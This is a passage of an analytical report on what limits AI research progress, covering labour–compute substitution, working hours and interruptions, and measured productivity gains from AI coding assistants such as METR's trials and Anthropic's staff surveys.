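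| Exponent on labour | Algorithmic progress with staff 4 times as fast | Overall progress | Staff speed-up needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 1.3 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 2.15 times | 1.75 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.6 times | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |

If research labour accelerates fourfold, the exponent on labour matters more than σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. With weights of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute, lowering σ from 1 to 0.71 only reduces the speed-up of algorithmic progress from about 2.15 to 1.95. Greenblatt thinks the formula is roughly right for changes of less than 30-fold but might fail for larger ones, where σ becomes much more important.

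The exponents are informed guesses, and evidence from budgets doesn't narrow them much. Ho and Whitfill's two thirds for compute leaves one third for labour, close to Greenblatt's low value. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, use 0.80 for labour and 0.20 for compute, based on payroll's share of the value that American research and development organisations produce. Their formula fits several long records of AI progress reasonably well, including papers, patents and computer chess ratings. But it describes a whole field over many decades, and frontier labs spend far less on people relative to equipment than most research organisations do, so 0.80 is probably too high for them.

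The same formula gives a rough idea of how much faster staff would have to work to make up for the proposed compute cap described earlier, which would cut compute for capabilities research by a factor of 4.4. They would have to work 3.4 times as fast with Greenblatt's central exponents, or about 32 times as fast with a labour exponent of 0.3. If σ were 0.5 and the weights were equal, no amount of labour would be enough. AI agents couldn't easily supply this labour, because their compute counts towards the cap.

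### What labs would have to measure

In two papers from September 2026, researchers ask for similar data. Cunningham and colleagues call the existing evidence on σ inconclusive. They want labs to publish their spending on experiments over time, broken down by type of research, and to count researchers separately from engineers. They found no data on how much compute labs use to run AI agents for research. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents.

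Economic theory does not settle how far research labour can replace compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI can replace human researchers, but leaves a full account of compute's roles to future work.

Better spending data would improve Whitfill and Wu's estimates, but the estimates still couldn't separate the effect of cheap chips from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. An experiment could do this, and Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues would vary labour as well. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest using AI agents as cheaper labour.

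A lab could randomly assign, say, 80 teams of agents to four groups. Every team would try to reduce the compute needed to train a model to a given standard.

- One group gets the normal amount of labour and experiment compute.
- One gets 16 times the labour.
- One gets 16 times the experiment compute.
- One gets 16 times both.

The lab would then test every team's method in the same larger training run, with compute that doesn't count towards the team's budget. It would have to count the chips used to run the agents as labour rather than compute, or the groups would differ in more ways than intended.

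The size of the change is important. If labour and compute have equal weights, extra labour alone would have these effects:

| σ | Labour × 4 | Labour × 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.71 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 6.3 |

With four times the labour, ordinary variation between teams could easily hide the difference between a σ of 0.71 and a σ of 1, but the predicted results are much further apart with 16 times the labour.

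Researchers can use the group with more of both inputs to test whether σ is below 1 without knowing the weights. If σ is exactly 1, multiplying the effect of extra labour by the effect of extra compute gives the effect of increasing both. If the product is smaller than this combined effect, labour and compute are complements, and if it is larger, they are substitutes. The test still works if large teams duplicate some of their work, as long as duplication reduces the returns to both inputs in the same way.

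Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a much cheaper version: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Suppose a manager answers 30%, 40% and 90%. The two separate gains would compound to 82% (1.3 × 1.4 = 1.82), so an answer of 90% for both implies that the manager thinks labour and compute are complements. But with equal weights, doubling labour should add 33% if σ is 0.5 and 41% if σ is 1, and few managers could guess accurately enough to distinguish the two.

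To test which of Whitfill and Wu's models is more accurate, the lab would have to repeat the experiment with larger target models. If teams need ten times the experiment compute to make the same progress on a model that takes ten times as much compute to train, the frontier-experiments model is right. If they need only slightly more, small experiments predict results on larger models well, and compute limits research less. Only a few companies could afford to run this test near the frontier.

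The teams would also need time to adapt. In the first few days, a team with 16 times its usual labour might run more of its usual experiments and wait for chips, as the critics of SlowCorp would expect. A short trial could make σ look lower than it would be in a lab that had reorganised its research around abundant labour.

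## What hours, extra duties and interruptions do to output

The hours a lab's researchers work vary even without a formal trial. Staff work through weekends before a launch, take a week off after it, or lose an afternoon to hiring interviews, while the computing cluster stays the same size. If research speeds up and slows down with their hours, labour is probably the limit. If the pace hardly changes, staff may be waiting for chips, or their extra hours may add little.

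Researchers have measured how hours, extra duties and interruptions affect output among munitions workers, judges and university scientists. These jobs differ from AI research in ways that affect how well the results apply to AI labs.

### Reported hours at AI labs

In October 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that top researchers and executives at the leading AI labs were working 80 to 100 hours a week. One of them, Anthropic's Batson, described the aim as trying to "speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years". The story, reprinted on Magzter, does not apply those hours to everyone at the labs, although PYMNTS's summary, *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*, attributes them to AI researchers without that qualification.

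Lower-ranking staff gave the BBC similar figures in 2026. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* reports their accounts of weeks-long development pushes at OpenAI and Anthropic that took more than 90 hours a week. One former technical employee of OpenAI, who left in 2025, had worked at least 70 hours most weeks and now works 50 to 60 at an AI start-up, except during sprints. That may be light for a start-up, since *The Pulse #142* (Orosz, 2025) describes weeks of 80 hours or more as becoming the norm there.

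These accounts are anonymous or hand-picked, and reporters have good reason to pick the most extreme. *The overestimated workweek revisited* (Robinson, Martin and colleagues, 2011) compared people's estimates of their hours with time diaries and found that those who reported the longest weeks also overestimated the most. A typical lab researcher may therefore work much less than 80 hours a week.

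OpenAI paused most of its operations for a week around the end of June 2025 so that staff could rest, according to The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent*. Some employees had been working up to 80 hours a week. A product manager said the company had planned the break and that everyone took it together so that nobody would feel left out.

No lab appears to have published a comparison of its research results in long and short weeks, or before and after a break. Even with such data, the effect of OpenAI's week off would be hard to isolate, because Meta was hiring away OpenAI's researchers at the time. One executive warned staff that Meta would use the break to press them for quick decisions. Training runs can also continue while people are on holiday, so some research might have progressed that week without them.

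Some of the harm from long hours may appear only when people leave. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab in the summer of 2026, saying that being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health. Days later, she was reported to be rejoining OpenAI to work on AI that improves AI. Her departure may have done little harm to the field as a whole, but she was the fourth co-founder to leave the start-up within a year.

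### Munitions workers in the First World War

The best-known evidence on long hours comes from British munitions factories, where weeks of 70 to 90 hours were common early in the First World War. A government committee sent investigators to find out whether such weeks produced more shells. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) reanalysed the investigators' records with modern statistics.

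The main data cover four groups in one large factory, mostly in 1916: about 100 women shaping fuse bodies, 40 women cutting screw threads, 56 men on heavier work and 15 teenage boys. There are 122 weekly observations of output and average hours worked. The hours range from 24 to 72.5 a week and exclude meals, absences and setting up.

Below 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Above 49 hours it rose more and more slowly, and it peaked at about 63. Workers produced about as much in 70 hours as in 56. With H for weekly hours, a simple formula reproduces these turning points:

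output = H, if H is 49 or less

output = H − (H − 49)² / 28, if H is more than 49

The unit is the amount a worker produced in an hour of a normal week.

| Hours worked | Output, in normal hours | Value of one more hour |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 1 |
| 49 | 49 | 1 |
| 55 | 53.7 | 0.57 |
| 60 | 55.7 | 0.21 |
| 63 | 56 | 0 |
| 70 | 54.3 | −0.5 |

A manager looking at average output per hour could easily miss that the last 14 hours of a 70-hour week add nothing, because the average is still 78% of normal.

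For the same total hours, output was about 10% lower in weeks when people worked on Sunday instead of resting. Pencavel estimated that a 70-hour week of seven ten-hour days produced slightly less than a 48-hour week of six eight-hour days.

Pencavel concedes that a study with so few observations may seem almost anecdotal. Hours varied with military demand, holidays, illness and shortages of material rather than at random, and some of these could have affected output directly. People who fell ill from overwork dropped out of the records, so the figures describe those who coped best and probably understate the damage. Wartime patriotism may also have hidden some fatigue. Pencavel chose to try a 49-hour threshold because a 48-hour week became common soon after the war, and then found that it fitted the data better than the alternatives.

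If the munitions curve did apply to a frontier lab, very long weeks would gain it little. If everyone went from 50 hours to 70 and effective work rose by the same 40%, algorithmic progress would be about 20% faster under Greenblatt's formula from the previous section, which puts an exponent of 0.55 on labour. But on the munitions curve the extra 20 hours add only about 9% to effective work, so progress would be less than 5% faster. If the longer week also took away the rest day, progress would be slightly slower than at 50 hours.

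Unlike AI research, shaping fuse bodies was physical and repetitive, and most workers were paid a fixed amount per piece. Researchers may last longer because they can vary their tasks and spend part of the day waiting for runs. Pencavel allowed that the threshold might be higher in other jobs, according to soon.works' *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?*. But mistakes do more damage in research, where a tired researcher can misread a small test and send a useless idea to a run that takes weeks. The munitions data also stop at 72.5 hours, so they can't show what happens at 90.

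Fatigue can also reduce hourly output at much shorter hours. *Working hours and productivity* (Collewet and Sauermann, 2017) studied Dutch call-centre agents, many of them part-time, and found that 1% more working time produced only about 0.9% more answered calls. None of the agents worked more than about 43 hours a week, as soon.works notes, so the munitions curve would predict no such loss. Either fatigue starts earlier than Pencavel's weekly data can show or the two jobs tire people differently, and in both cases no single threshold suits every kind of work.

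A sprint could also reduce output after it ends, if tired people produce less the following week even though their hours are back to normal. A lab that judges the sprint by what was finished by its last day would miss this loss. Pencavel, in *Recovery from Work and the Productivity of Working Hours*, examines this possibility by relating the munitions workers' output in each week to their hours in neighbouring weeks.

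### Trials of shorter weeks

Controlled trials of shorter hours are easier to interpret than wartime records, but most measure how people feel rather than how much they produce.

*The impact of reduced worktime on sleep and perceived stress* (Schiller, Lekander and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomized trial at 33 public-sector workplaces in Sweden, with 580 full-time employees. Staff at the workplaces assigned shorter hours worked 25% less for 18 months on full pay. They slept about 23 minutes longer on workdays and reported less stress than the comparison group. But the workplaces received money to hire extra staff, so the trial wasn't designed to show whether the same people could do the same work in less time.

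*Work time reduction via a 4-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being* (Fan, Schor and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries through six-month trials of a four-day week without pay cuts. Burnout fell, and job satisfaction and health improved, compared with 285 employees at 12 companies that had not made the change. The organisations had volunteered, and many had reorganised their work beforehand to cut activities such as unnecessary meetings. Employees also gave their own ability to work higher ratings, but they presumably wanted to keep the four-day week, which may have influenced their answers.

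A lab on 80-hour weeks can't learn much from either trial, because the employees started at around 40 hours. At that level, the munitions curve predicts that cutting hours by a fifth cuts output by a fifth unless people organise their work better. The same curve suggests that going from 80 hours to 60 wouldn't reduce output at all, but no controlled trial seems to have tested this on researchers. OpenAI encouraged other companies in 2026 to experiment with four-day weeks, but the former employee who spoke to the BBC said the company hadn't tried one while they were there.

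### Time lost and papers lost

Extra duties reduce the time available for research even when total working hours stay the same. At a university, these duties are mainly teaching and grant applications. A lab researcher is more likely to interview candidates, help with a launch or get called when a system fails. TechSpot reports that Amin Shali, a former Google employee, said the company had moved processors and storage to AI projects. He said this made other teams' systems fail more often, and engineers then worked through the night to fix them.

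The 2020 pandemic is the closest thing to an experiment on scientists' research time, because it changed almost all their schedules at once for reasons unrelated to their work. *Unequal effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientists* (Myers, Tham and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 4,535 heads of research groups in the United States and Europe that April. Their average working week had fallen from 61 hours to 54. Scientists with a child under five lost the most research time, 17% more than otherwise similar colleagues. Research time fell a lot in fields that need laboratories and relatively little in mathematics, statistics, computer science and economics.

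These hours are self-reported and don't measure results. A follow-up paper, *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2021), found that by January 2021 the average week was only about two hours shorter than before the pandemic. But 27% of scientists said they had started no new projects in 2020, up from 9% the year before. They had apparently continued existing work and put off starting anything new.

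That kind of loss takes a long time to show up in the number of papers. Suppose a scientist starts a project every three months and each takes 18 months to finish. If the scientist skips one start, finished projects still appear on schedule for well over a year, and then one is missing. Anyone who counted papers only in the first year would conclude that the interruption did no harm.

AI research moves faster, so a similar gap might appear within months. A lab that pulls its researchers onto a product for six weeks could still release its next model on time, because it had already tested the main ideas. The loss would appear in the following model, when many other things would also have changed.

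Besides taking up scientists' time, the pandemic closed buildings, ended chance conversations and made people ill or anxious. But AI researchers work in one of the fields that lost least, because they can run experiments from home. Losing access to a computing cluster would affect them much as a closed laboratory affects other scientists.

Evidence on teaching is less clear. *Unraveling the Academic Productivity of Economists* (Taylor, Fender and Burke, 2006) studied 715 academic economists and found that those with more teaching and administrative work published less. But departments may give more teaching to people who were already publishing little, and the study can't fully rule this out.

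Teaching may also improve research. *Graduate Students' Teaching Experiences Improve Their Methodological Research Skills* (Feldon, Peugh and colleagues, 2011) compared research proposals that 95 science students wrote at the beginning and end of an academic year. Students who both taught and did research improved more at framing hypotheses and designing experiments than those who only did research. However, the students weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, and the study assessed their proposals rather than their research results. Still, explaining a method to a beginner can help a researcher practice spotting its flaws. A lab researcher who helps newcomers may lose hours but run fewer wasted experiments afterwards.

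Leave from teaching should have the opposite effect. *Sabbatical Leave* (Oranit Davidson, Dov Eden and colleagues, 2010), the best-known matched study of such leave, paired 129 academics on sabbatical with 129 similar colleagues who stayed at work. Well-being rose among those on leave and stayed the same among the others. The study didn't measure research output, and it would take years of follow-up to learn whether those on leave wrote more papers.

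Grant applications take a lot of researchers' time. *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (Herbert, Barnett and colleagues, 2013) estimated that Australian scientists spent 550 working years preparing 3,727 applications to one funding round in health research. A new proposal took 38 working days on average, and about four in five applications failed. If the failed applications took as long as the successful ones, they used up more than 400 of those years.

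Australia may have lost less than 400 years' worth of papers, because writing a proposal forces a scientist to plan, and some of that planning is still useful after a rejection. In *The important thing is not to win, it is to take part*, Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2019) found that scientists who entered a Swiss grant competition went on to publish more than those who didn't, whether or not they won. Scientists with a promising idea may be more likely to enter, so part of the difference could have appeared without the competition. A lab's internal requests for compute could have a similar benefit. A researcher who spends two days justifying an experiment runs fewer experiments, but may also drop one that wouldn't have worked.

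### Too many projects at once

Spreading the same hours over too many projects can also reduce a researcher's output. Suppose a researcher has two projects that each need ten days of work. Doing one and then the other finishes them on days 10 and 20. Alternating between them every day finishes them on days 19 and 20. Even if switching takes no time, alternating delays the first project by nine days without finishing the second any sooner.

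Judges face a similar choice between opening new cases and finishing old ones. *Don't spread yourself too thin* (Coviello, Ichino and Persico, 2010) studied judges at a labour court in Milan. The court assigned cases by lottery, and a rule required a first hearing within 60 days, so judges who happened to receive a cluster of new cases came under pressure to open many at once. This chance variation helps separate the effect of juggling cases from the possibility that judges who juggle might be slower or busier anyway. Judges who received these clusters took longer to finish similar sets of cases. A later version, *The Inefficiency of Worker Time Use*, found no sign that juggling made decisions worse, as measured by how many the losing side appealed.

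Juggling can reduce the number of finished projects as well as delay them, as Coviello, Ichino and Persico (2014), in *Time Allocation and Task Juggling*, show with a mathematical model. The cause is a growing pile of half-finished work. Suppose each project takes one week of a researcher's time, so that someone who works on one at a time finishes one a week. The researcher instead starts s projects a week and divides the time equally among everything that is open. If s is above 1, the pile grows by s − f a week, where f is the number of projects finished per week. Each project gets a smaller and smaller share of the researcher's time, and in the long run:

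f = s · e^(−(s − f))

The table applies this formula to a year of 50 working weeks.

| Projects started per week | Finished in a year | Still open at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1, one at a time | 50 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 39 | 23 |
| 1.5 | 31 | 44 |
| 2 | 20 | 80 |

The researcher works equally hard in every row. Someone who starts twice as many projects as they can finish completes 40% as many projects as someone who works on one at a time.

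Even well-organised people can end up juggling too many projects. In the 2014 model, clients or co-workers each press the worker to start on their own project first. Each request is reasonable, but together they slow everyone down. A senior researcher whom ten colleagues ask for "a quick look" faces much the same problem. The model also implies that juggling makes extra effort less worthwhile, so an overloaded person can't necessarily catch up by working harder.

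A senior researcher's work is more like a judge's than a munitions worker's, because researchers and judges both spend their time making decisions that they can't easily hand to someone else. But a court case has a clear end, while a research project may deserve to be dropped halfway through, and opening several projects is a good way to find out which ones to drop. Unlike a judge, a researcher may also want to start a project before a rival does, even if that delays other work.

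The biggest difference is that experiments run on their own. Suppose each of two projects needs five rounds, and each round takes a day of the researcher's work followed by a day of computing. A researcher who does one project at a time sits idle every second day and finishes on days 10 and 20. It is better here to work on each project while the other runs, which finishes them on days 10 and 11.

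With four such projects, the advantage depends on how many the researcher has open at once. If the researcher rotates among all four, they finish on days 18 to 21, on average day 19.5. If the researcher does them in pairs, the first pair finishes on days 10 and 11 and the second on days 20 and 21, on average day 15.5. The best number of open projects is roughly the number needed to fill the waiting time, because with more, projects wait for the researcher instead of the chips.

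None of these examples includes the effort of switching between tasks. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) tested that effort in *The Cost of Interrupted Work* by having 48 people answer a set of emails and interrupting some of them with questions. The interrupted people finished the emails faster, not counting the time spent on the interruptions, and made no more mistakes, but they reported more stress, frustration and time pressure. People seem able to make up for interruptions by hurrying, at least for the 20 minutes or so that the task took. But answering emails requires little memory of what came before. A researcher trying to work out why a training run went wrong may have to keep a dozen possible causes in mind, and could lose much more from a single question.

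### When ten lost hours matter

Ten hours of extra duties can reduce a researcher's output substantially or not at all, depending on whether the researcher's time or computing capacity limits the number of experiments. Suppose a researcher works 50 hours a week, and each experiment takes three hours to prepare and one to interpret. If the team's share of the cluster can run ten experiments a week, the researcher needs only 40 hours for them, so losing ten hours to interviews doesn't change the number of experiments. If the share can run 20, the researcher's time is the limit, and the same interviews reduce the number from 12.5 to 10 a week.

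Even the first case assumes that the researcher was doing nothing useful in the spare time. If the researcher would have used those ten hours to replace the two weakest experiments with better ones, the lab loses quality that a count of experiments doesn't measure. People who emphasize researchers' skill would expect this loss to be large when chips are scarce.

Lost hours can do far more harm when other people or machines are waiting for a decision. Suppose a training run on 10,000 chips goes wrong, and the only person who can decide whether to restart it is away for ten hours. The lab loses 100,000 chip-hours, or $200,000 if a chip costs $2 an hour. A second person who could make the decision would prevent most of that loss without anyone working longer.

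The timing of interruptions also matters when experiments run overnight. A researcher who loses the last hour of the day may not get that night's experiment ready, and the chips could sit idle until morning. Losing an hour the next morning only delays reading the results. A lab could therefore protect a good deal of research by moving meetings from the end of the day to the morning, without shortening them. This helps less if the cluster always has a queue, because another team's experiment would use the chips.

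These examples suggest that very long weeks keep researchers available, a benefit the munitions curve leaves out. A researcher who is around for 80 hours may do little extra work in the last 30 but can restart a failed run at midnight. That is valuable to a lab with expensive chips, even if the researcher is tired. But a rota would provide the same cover, and agents can watch for routine failures. If a lab needs the same few people at all hours, it has probably let too many decisions depend on them.

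Labs could measure some of these effects by studying absences that already happen. Jury service, for example, takes employees away from work more or less at random, unlike holidays, which people tend to arrange around deadlines. A lab could compare teams that lost a member to jury service with similar teams that didn't, and track how many chips were idle, how long finished results waited and how many new projects began over the following months. Few people serve on a jury in a given year, so even a lab with thousands of employees might need to collect data for several years.

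## What AI assistants do to researchers' workload and output

An AI assistant shrinks one part of a researcher's work. Someone who used to spend a day writing code now specifies what the code should do, waits for it, checks it and chooses between versions. Output should rise a lot if writing code was holding research back, but much less if the limit was checking, deciding or waiting for chips, as Amdahl's law implies.

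Published estimates of AI assistants' effect on developers range from a 19% slowdown in finishing tasks, in early 2025, to an eightfold increase in the amount of code merged, in mid-2026. Models improved enormously between those dates, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because they measure different things.

### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment on AI assistants, which took place between February and June 2025. The participants were 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects were large and mature, averaging 1.1 million lines of code.

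The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, averaging about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. Because they defined the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't make AI look better by splitting the work into more pieces or writing longer code. When they could use AI, most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks.

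| | Change in time with AI | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 119 minutes |

The measured slowdown has a wide margin of error, from 2% to 39%, but even its lower end is far from what anyone expected.

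Becker and colleagues also labelled screen recordings of 74 tasks in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible on the screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. In this trial, then, writing prompts and checking output took longer than the coding they replaced.

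The developers knew their projects very well, which made it hard for AI to help them. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best, and they said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how the project worked. Becker and colleagues thought people starting small projects or working in unfamiliar code could still gain a lot. Much of a lab's research code is probably closer to those cases, since a script for one experiment may be only a few days old.

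The 19% figure is out of date as a measure of what AI does for developers, because companies have replaced those models several times. The gap between the developers' estimates and the measured times is still relevant, since many later figures rely on people's own estimates. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which people may easily mistake for taking less time.

### Why METR couldn't repeat the trial

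In August 2025, METR started a larger trial in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones took 4% less. Neither result rules out a small slowdown, because the margins of error run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

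METR doesn't trust these figures, because by then many developers didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Some refused to take part. Among those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One participant compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Another completed none of the tasks assigned as "AI-disallowed".

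Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can change the result a good deal. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to one hour each, which saves 26% of the total time. If the developer leaves out those two, the trial measures a saving of only 10%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. It believes AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. The developers' reluctance is also weak evidence, because most developers in the first trial liked using Cursor even though AI was slowing them down. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have kept some people away.

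Task times were also hard to measure in the trial, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long either task had taken. An experiment that times one task at a time can miss most of the benefit of running several agents at once.

### Time saved and value added

METR (2026) estimated time savings from 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. It used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each session. Dividing that by the time the staff actually spent gave time-savings factors ranging from 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. The person with the highest factor ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the other six mostly ran one.

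METR calls these figures a soft upper bound on the gain in productivity. The model's time estimates were usually longer than people's, and the transcripts don't cover work staff did without the agent. Staff also used AI for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which take a long time by hand but have little value. Across eight merged changes by one person, about 47% of the estimated time was for work that person wouldn't have done without AI.

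A tool that does a week's work in an hour saves 39 hours only if someone would otherwise have spent the week on it. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data when a plain chart would have been almost as useful. This saves a lot of time compared with building the dashboard by hand, but it hardly benefits the project.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported finishing tasks three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in value were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times across three differently worded questions. On one of those questions, respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times a year later.

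Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two of the value questions. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain. The sample is also unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

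A company could get better answers by asking managers, as METR recommends, how much more valuable their teams' work has become. METR also suggests a stricter test, in which the company asks people how much money they would want for giving up AI for a month, then takes it away from some of them.

### Anthropic's code and its staff poll

At Anthropic, the amount of code merged per engineer per day hardly changed from 2021 to 2024. It was 2.5 times that level by the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, and 8 times in the second. This measure is total code divided by the number of contributors, so a few people running many agents could account for a good part of the rise.

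In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The poll asked about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some low-value extra work. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because of METR's findings about such estimates, but considers it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

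Claude does some work that would not otherwise have been done. In April 2026 it made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. It would not have made sense to assign someone to the job for that long, so counting it as four years of research labour would greatly overstate the benefit.

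Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing about the exact question it asked or how long people thought about it. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that AI helped about as much as having everyone work 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times for engineering alone. If convinced that the speedup was truly fourfold, Greenblatt would move the median forecast for AI that can automate coding from four years away to about 1.3.

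An earlier staff survey at Anthropic probably had the opposite bias, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The company asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it, and used the answers to argue that the model was not close to automating research. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.

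Staff could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a danger threshold. Anthropic asked the five people who initially gave higher answers to clarify what they meant, but didn't follow up with people who might have guessed too low. METR pointed out that Anthropic's original report counted one of the five as a no, though that person never answered the question directly. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, but based this mainly on other evidence.

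Anthropic's two surveys covered different things, so their biases don't cancel out. In one, Anthropic asked how much AI was helping, which people tend to overestimate. In the other, it asked whether AI could replace a colleague, in a way that encouraged people to say no.

### Several kinds of uplift in one week

"Four times as productive" can mean several things. Greenblatt separates four of them:

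- Serial labour acceleration, explained earlier, expresses the benefit of AI as a speed-up of all staff.
- Parallel labour acceleration is the factor by which the company would have to grow, with similar people and no AI, to achieve as much.
- Current-work acceleration is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
- The share of work done by AI is usually a share of something countable, such as lines of code.

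METR's survey adds a fifth possibility, which is how much faster people would do the tasks they would have chosen without AI.

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week coding and 20 hours on other work, and AI makes coding eight times as fast. The researcher still codes for 20 hours but produces eight times as much code, 90% of it written by AI. The value of the research follows a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights on code and other work. The table gives the uplift for this researcher's week, or for a company of such researchers.

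| Measure | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the old mix of tasks | 40 ÷ (20/8 + 20) | 1.8 times |
| Serial labour acceleration | √8 | 2.8 times |
| Parallel labour acceleration, if output grows with staff^0.8 | 2.8^(1/0.8) | 3.7 times |
| Current-work acceleration | (20 × 8 + 20) ÷ 40 | 4.5 times |
| Share of code written by AI | | 90% |

The current-work figure is so high because it counts all the additional code at the hours it would have taken to write by hand, including code that nobody would otherwise have written. No other measure in the table comes near the tenfold gain that the 90% might seem to imply, since a person now writes only a tenth of the lines.

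In this example, "about four times" is a reasonable answer to the question about current work, although the serial acceleration is only 2.8. METR guesses that people who answer Anthropic's surveys are thinking about the work they now do with AI. Anthropic's fourfold median and a much lower serial acceleration could therefore both be right, but Greenblatt's formula for algorithmic progress, described earlier, needs the serial figure rather than the median.

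### From eight times the code to research output

Serial acceleration is difficult to ask people about, but Kwa derives it from the amount of code instead. Let C be the code a researcher produces, O the output of all other work (thinking, writing, talking to colleagues) and β the weight on code:

research output = C^β · O^(1−β)

Under this formula, someone who divides their time as well as possible spends a share β of it on coding, so β can be inferred from the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa uses one half, roughly the median of what people consider reasonable. If C and O both equal 1 before AI, and C then rises to 8 while O stays the same, research output becomes 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times what it was.

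That assumes AI gives no help outside coding. If it also made the other work 1.3 times as productive, the answer would be 3.2.

The Cobb-Douglas form assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. Here σ describes how easily coding can replace a researcher's other work, and has nothing to do with how easily labour can replace compute. Kwa repeats the calculation for other values of σ, using the CES function. If g is the speed-up of coding per hour, M the growth in code and U the growth in research output, then for any σ other than 1:

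U = [β · g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Anthropic has published M but not g, so Kwa looks for the g that makes M equal to 8 and calculates U from it.

| σ | Speed-up of coding per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 0.7 | 12.5 times | 32% | 2.80 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
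| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

Research output is nearly the same whether σ is 0.5 or 2, because the lower value implies a larger coding speed-up but makes the extra code less useful. If σ is 0.5, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers move time away from coding. They would then produce eight times as much code only if coding had become 23 times as fast. If σ is 2, extra code is much more useful and researchers spend most of their time on it, so a speed-up of 4.8 times is enough to explain the same amount of code.

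The cancellation is close only because code output grew 8-fold. Kwa shows that with equal weights, small changes in σ around 1 make no difference when code grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If code had grown 20-fold, the same formulas would give a gain of 3.4 times for a σ of 0.5 and 6 times for a σ of 2. The estimate will therefore become less reliable if Anthropic's code output keeps rising.

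The growth in code also puts a lower limit on σ. If coding and other work had to stay in fixed proportion, researchers could at most double their code, by splitting all the time they saved between the two. Kwa thinks coding is less than 23 times as fast as it was and still takes more than 17% of researchers' time, so σ should be above 0.5. Anthropic could narrow this estimate by publishing how much time its researchers now spend coding.

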